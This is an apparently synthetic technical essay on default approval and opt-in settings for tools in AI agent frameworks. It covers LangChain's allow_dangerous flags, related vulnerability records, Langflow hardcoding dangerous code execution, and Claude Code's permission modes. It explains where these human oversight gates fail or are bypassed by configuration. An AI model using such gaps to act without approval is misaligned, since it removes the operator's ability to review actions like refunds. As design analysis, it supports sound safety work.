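In Microsoft Agent Framework, the `FileAccessProvider` tools read, write and delete files in a shared store, and most of them ran without approval by default. On June 18, 2026, *Require approval for file-access tools with read-only auto-approval* (westey-m, 2026) proposed requiring approval for these tools by default and automatically approving the read-only ones. One reason was that an agent could alter the files "without any host oversight". Another was that the file tools couldn't demonstrate the framework's new approval middleware while they ran without approval. This was a proposal, so developers should check the default in their installed version.

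Vercel's Chat SDK does much the same for its message tools. In both cases the people who write the tools also write the labels, so the labels deserve more trust than an unknown MCP server's annotations. But the labels describe only the tool in general, so a reviewer can't learn from a file tool's label whether a particular file matters.

For some tools, maintainers can restrict what the tool does instead of asking for approval. Langroid, another agent library, can evaluate expressions that a model writes to analyze a data table. According to Langroid's *Code injection protection*, the `full_eval` option is `False` by default, which limits these expressions to operations on a safe list. This works in a headless run because nobody has to approve anything. The nearest equivalent for refunds would be a maximum amount, but only the shop can choose a sensible limit.

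### Denying what nobody has approved

Many agents run with nobody available to answer approval requests. This is a strong argument against a default that waits for a person, but a weaker one against a default that denies, because code can handle a denial. In AI SDK, an automatic denial returns a denied tool output, with a reason if the developer supplied one. An agent working through complaints overnight could therefore finish its drafts and list the refunds for a manager to issue in the morning.

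For this to work, the developer has to tell the model what to do after a denial, and somebody has to read the list. If neither happens, the job appears to finish but leaves work undone, and the developer may use a bypass mode to fix it.

### Refusing to start

LangChain used the last design for some of its ready-made tools:

```python
RequestsGetTool(requests_wrapper=TextRequestsWrapper())
# ValueError: You must set allow_dangerous_requests to True ...

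RequestsGetTool(requests_wrapper=TextRequestsWrapper(),
                allow_dangerous_requests=True)   # works
```

The error appears when the program creates the tool, before the model makes any calls, so the developer sees it on the first run. Once the argument is `True`, the tool runs every call without asking for approval. The argument only records that a developer accepted the risk. LangChain's reference entry for the same argument on another component, *allow_dangerous_requests*, describes it as a flag "to force users to acknowledge the risks".

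LangChain had first tried moving dangerous code to a separate package. In October 2023, its *Deprecate PythonRepl tools and Pandas/Xorbits/Spark DataFrame/Python/CSV agents* deprecated several agents in the main package and sent developers to `langchain-experimental` instead. These agents ran Python code that the model had written, which LangChain considered safe to run only in a sandbox.

On March 7, 2024, *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool* (Yurtsev, 2024) added the argument `allow_dangerous_requests` to tools that make web requests. It also added `allow_dangerous_tools` to a function that loads tools by name, including a tool that runs terminal commands. The documentation already described the tools as dangerous, and Eugene Yurtsev, a LangChain maintainer, wrote that it was "not clear whether adding an opt-in parameter is necessary or not".

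Most tools carry some risk, but according to the error message for `allow_dangerous_tools`, he had in mind those whose risk is "not intuitively obvious". For example, a tool that fetches web pages can also reach private addresses that are accessible only from the company's own server. By this standard, a refund tool wouldn't need the argument, because any developer can see that it moves money.

A few months later, Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* added `allow_dangerous_code` to agents that answer questions about data tables. His reason was similar. He wanted to make it obvious to developers that these agents write and run Python internally.

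Security databases treated the missing opt-in as a flaw in itself. In the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, *langchain_experimental Code Execution via Python REPL access* (2024) gives earlier releases a severity of 7.8 out of 10 for providing Python access "without an opt-in step". OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2828* (2025) gives the web-request toolkit in `langchain-community` 0.0.27 the maximum score of 10 and lists 0.0.28 as the fix. Version 0.0.28 came out five days after Yurtsev's March change, so the fix was probably the new argument. If so, the fix only requires a developer to opt in, and a toolkit with the argument set to `True` can still reach private addresses.

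LangChain's maintainers didn't always accept the databases' assessments. In June 2024, Yurtsev and Friis removed the Python-running tool from `langchain-community` in *Remove Python REPL from community*. They denied that it was "an actual security risk" and described the removal as a way to "appease blanket security policies" that only look for a particular function in the code. A cautious default can therefore reflect what security scanners flag as much as what maintainers think is dangerous.

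### Where the "dangerous" arguments stop working

The arguments protect only the components that check them. In July 2026, LangChain's documentation still showed developers how to make their own tool from a function that runs Python, with a caution but no argument to set. The newer `create_agent` function has no equivalent argument.

An application built on the library can also make the choice for all its users. LangChain's agent for CSV files required developers to decide whether to allow dangerous code, and Langflow, a visual program for building AI workflows, hardcoded `allow_dangerous_code=True` when it used that agent. According to OSV's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026), an attacker could use this to take over the server, and people running Langflow had no setting to turn it off. The record lists a severity of 9.8, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-27966* lists version 1.8.0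 as the fix.

LangChain (2026) released `langchain-community` 0.4.2 on May 22 with a notice that it is retiring the package, and it gives the same notice for `langchain-experimental`. Its reference documentation still lists `False` as the default for `allow_dangerous_requests`, and its *create_pandas_dataframe_agent* page does the same for `allow_dangerous_code`. In the forum thread *Langchain-community sunset*, one user reports that the project no longer accepts contributions, and another recommends applying fixes in a private copy. Many programs still depend on `langchain-community`. The pepy.tech page *langchain-community* lists 27.6 million downloads in 30 days in mid-2026, including downloads by automated test systems.

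A library could apply this design to approvals by giving `needs_approval` no default value. The developer would then have to write `True` or `False` for each tool before the program would start. Some developers would write `False` everywhere without thinking, but a reviewer could find those lines, and a colleague who added a tool later would also have to choose. This requires one extra argument per tool and makes quickstarts slightly longer, which seems a small burden for a library whose tools may issue refunds.

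### Who is responsible for the default

LangChain told developers in a 2024 error message that "it's your responsibility to understand which tools you're using". The company also distinguished security vulnerabilities from "developer responsibility" in its bug bounty rules that year, and excluded the experimental package.

LangChain's disclosure program, launched in July 2026, accepts reports of code vulnerabilities that affect a project's default behavior or common configurations. It excludes problems that appear only after a developer relaxes a secure default, and it treats a framework running the developer's code as designed as expected behavior. If a LangChain agent without middleware pays an $800 refund that no one has reviewed, that is probably expected behavior. If LangChain required approval by default, a flaw that let refunds skip the approval step would probably be LangChain's vulnerability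 to fix. A strict default therefore makes maintainers responsible for more flaws, which gives them another reason to avoid one.

The rules are reasonable for the developer's own code, which maintainers never see. Maintainers can observe their own tools, their documentation and the mistakes that people report. They can change the default, the error messages and the examples that developers copy. It is fair to hold them responsible for a quickstart that turns approvals off, but not for a refund function they have never heard of.

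The product's developer knows what each tool does and can set the approval option. But a developer who sells to many shops doesn't know each shop's refund limit or whether a manager works at night. The organization that deploys the product knows both, and it can also restrict credentials and read the logs. It often can't change the product's code, as Langflow's users found, so the developer should give it a setting for approvals.

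According to Anthropic, an organization can set tools from claude.ai connectors to "ask", and Claude Code then sends all calls to them to the approval callback, even if an allow rule matches or the session is in `bypassPermissions` mode. In `dontAsk` mode, it denies the calls instead. But the developer writes the callback, so one that approves everything would defeat the setting.

LangChain's *Security policy* recommends limiting an agent's permissions, assuming that the agent may use any access it has, and combining several protections. Its examples include read-only credentials and containers. This is good advice for an agent that answers questions about a database, but an agent that issues refunds needs permission to issue them. The three practices don't include asking a person for approval.

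Official guidance leaves the division of responsibility fairly open. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, a guide written with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* describes the guide's audience as developers, vendors and operators. A library's maintainers could count as developers or vendors, and so could a company that builds a product on the library. TechInformed lists design and configuration risks and accountability risks among the guide's five risk areas, and choosing an approval default involves both.

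AutoKaam's *Five Eyes spook shops warn agentic AI too wonky*, from an independent site, quotes guidance that organizations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. That would favor requiring approval for refunds, which are hard to recover, rather than for look-ups. But the guidance is meant for organizations planning a deployment, and they don't choose the library's default.

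### Changing a default that people already use

A program that relies on a default usually doesn't mention it in code, so changing the default can change the program's behavior on upgrade without changing anything a reviewer would read. If a new version of a library starts requiring approval, a program's nightly refunds stop and somebody investigates, but if it drops the requirement, the refunds go out without approval and nobody has a reason to look. Maintainers therefore need to give much more warning when they loosen a default than when they tighten one.

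LangChain's change in March 2024 was hard to miss, because programs that didn't set the new argument failed with an error that named it. Even so, LangChain's maintainers overlooked their own OpenAPI toolkits, which let an agent call web services. These toolkits create the same request tools but didn't pass the argument on, so they could no longer make requests. Lee later fixed them in *add allow_dangerous_requests for OpenAPI toolkits*.

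Developers got little warning from the version numbers. The web-request argument apparently arrived between 0.0.27 and 0.0.28, which looks like a minor fix. Yurtsev labeled the later `allow_dangerous_code` change "major", but OSV's record suggests it came out in 0.0.61, another small step. Many projects install small updates automatically and hold back major ones, so a label in a change's title helps only people who read the list of changes. The same applies to the "[BREAKING]" label on westey-m's proposal for Microsoft's file tools, unless the release number also signals a breaking change.

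A safer approach is to first release a version that keeps the old default but warns whenever the option is unset. Developers can then set the value they want explicitly before the next major release changes the default for everyone else. LangChain is following part of this sequence as it moves to per-call approval requests. Teams should make their automated tests fail when such a warning appears, as with the Claude Agent SDK's warning about skipped callbacks.

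Maintainers can also avoid breaking existing applications by leaving a new protection off by default. Signatures for approval requests are optional in AI SDK, which describes this as backward compatible. However, existing applications stay unprotected until a developer reads about the option and turns it on.

A library can also apply the new default only to new agents, as Anthropic did when it changed the guided setup for Managed Agents. Old agents keep working, but a reviewer then has to find out how each one was created.

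Teams that never upgrade keep the old default. By pepy.tech's count, the latest version of `langchain-community` accounted for only 30.1% of downloads over the previous quarter, although part of that quarter was before its release. Publishing a vulnerability record can alert some of these teams, because automated scanners check a project's installed versions against databases such as OSV.
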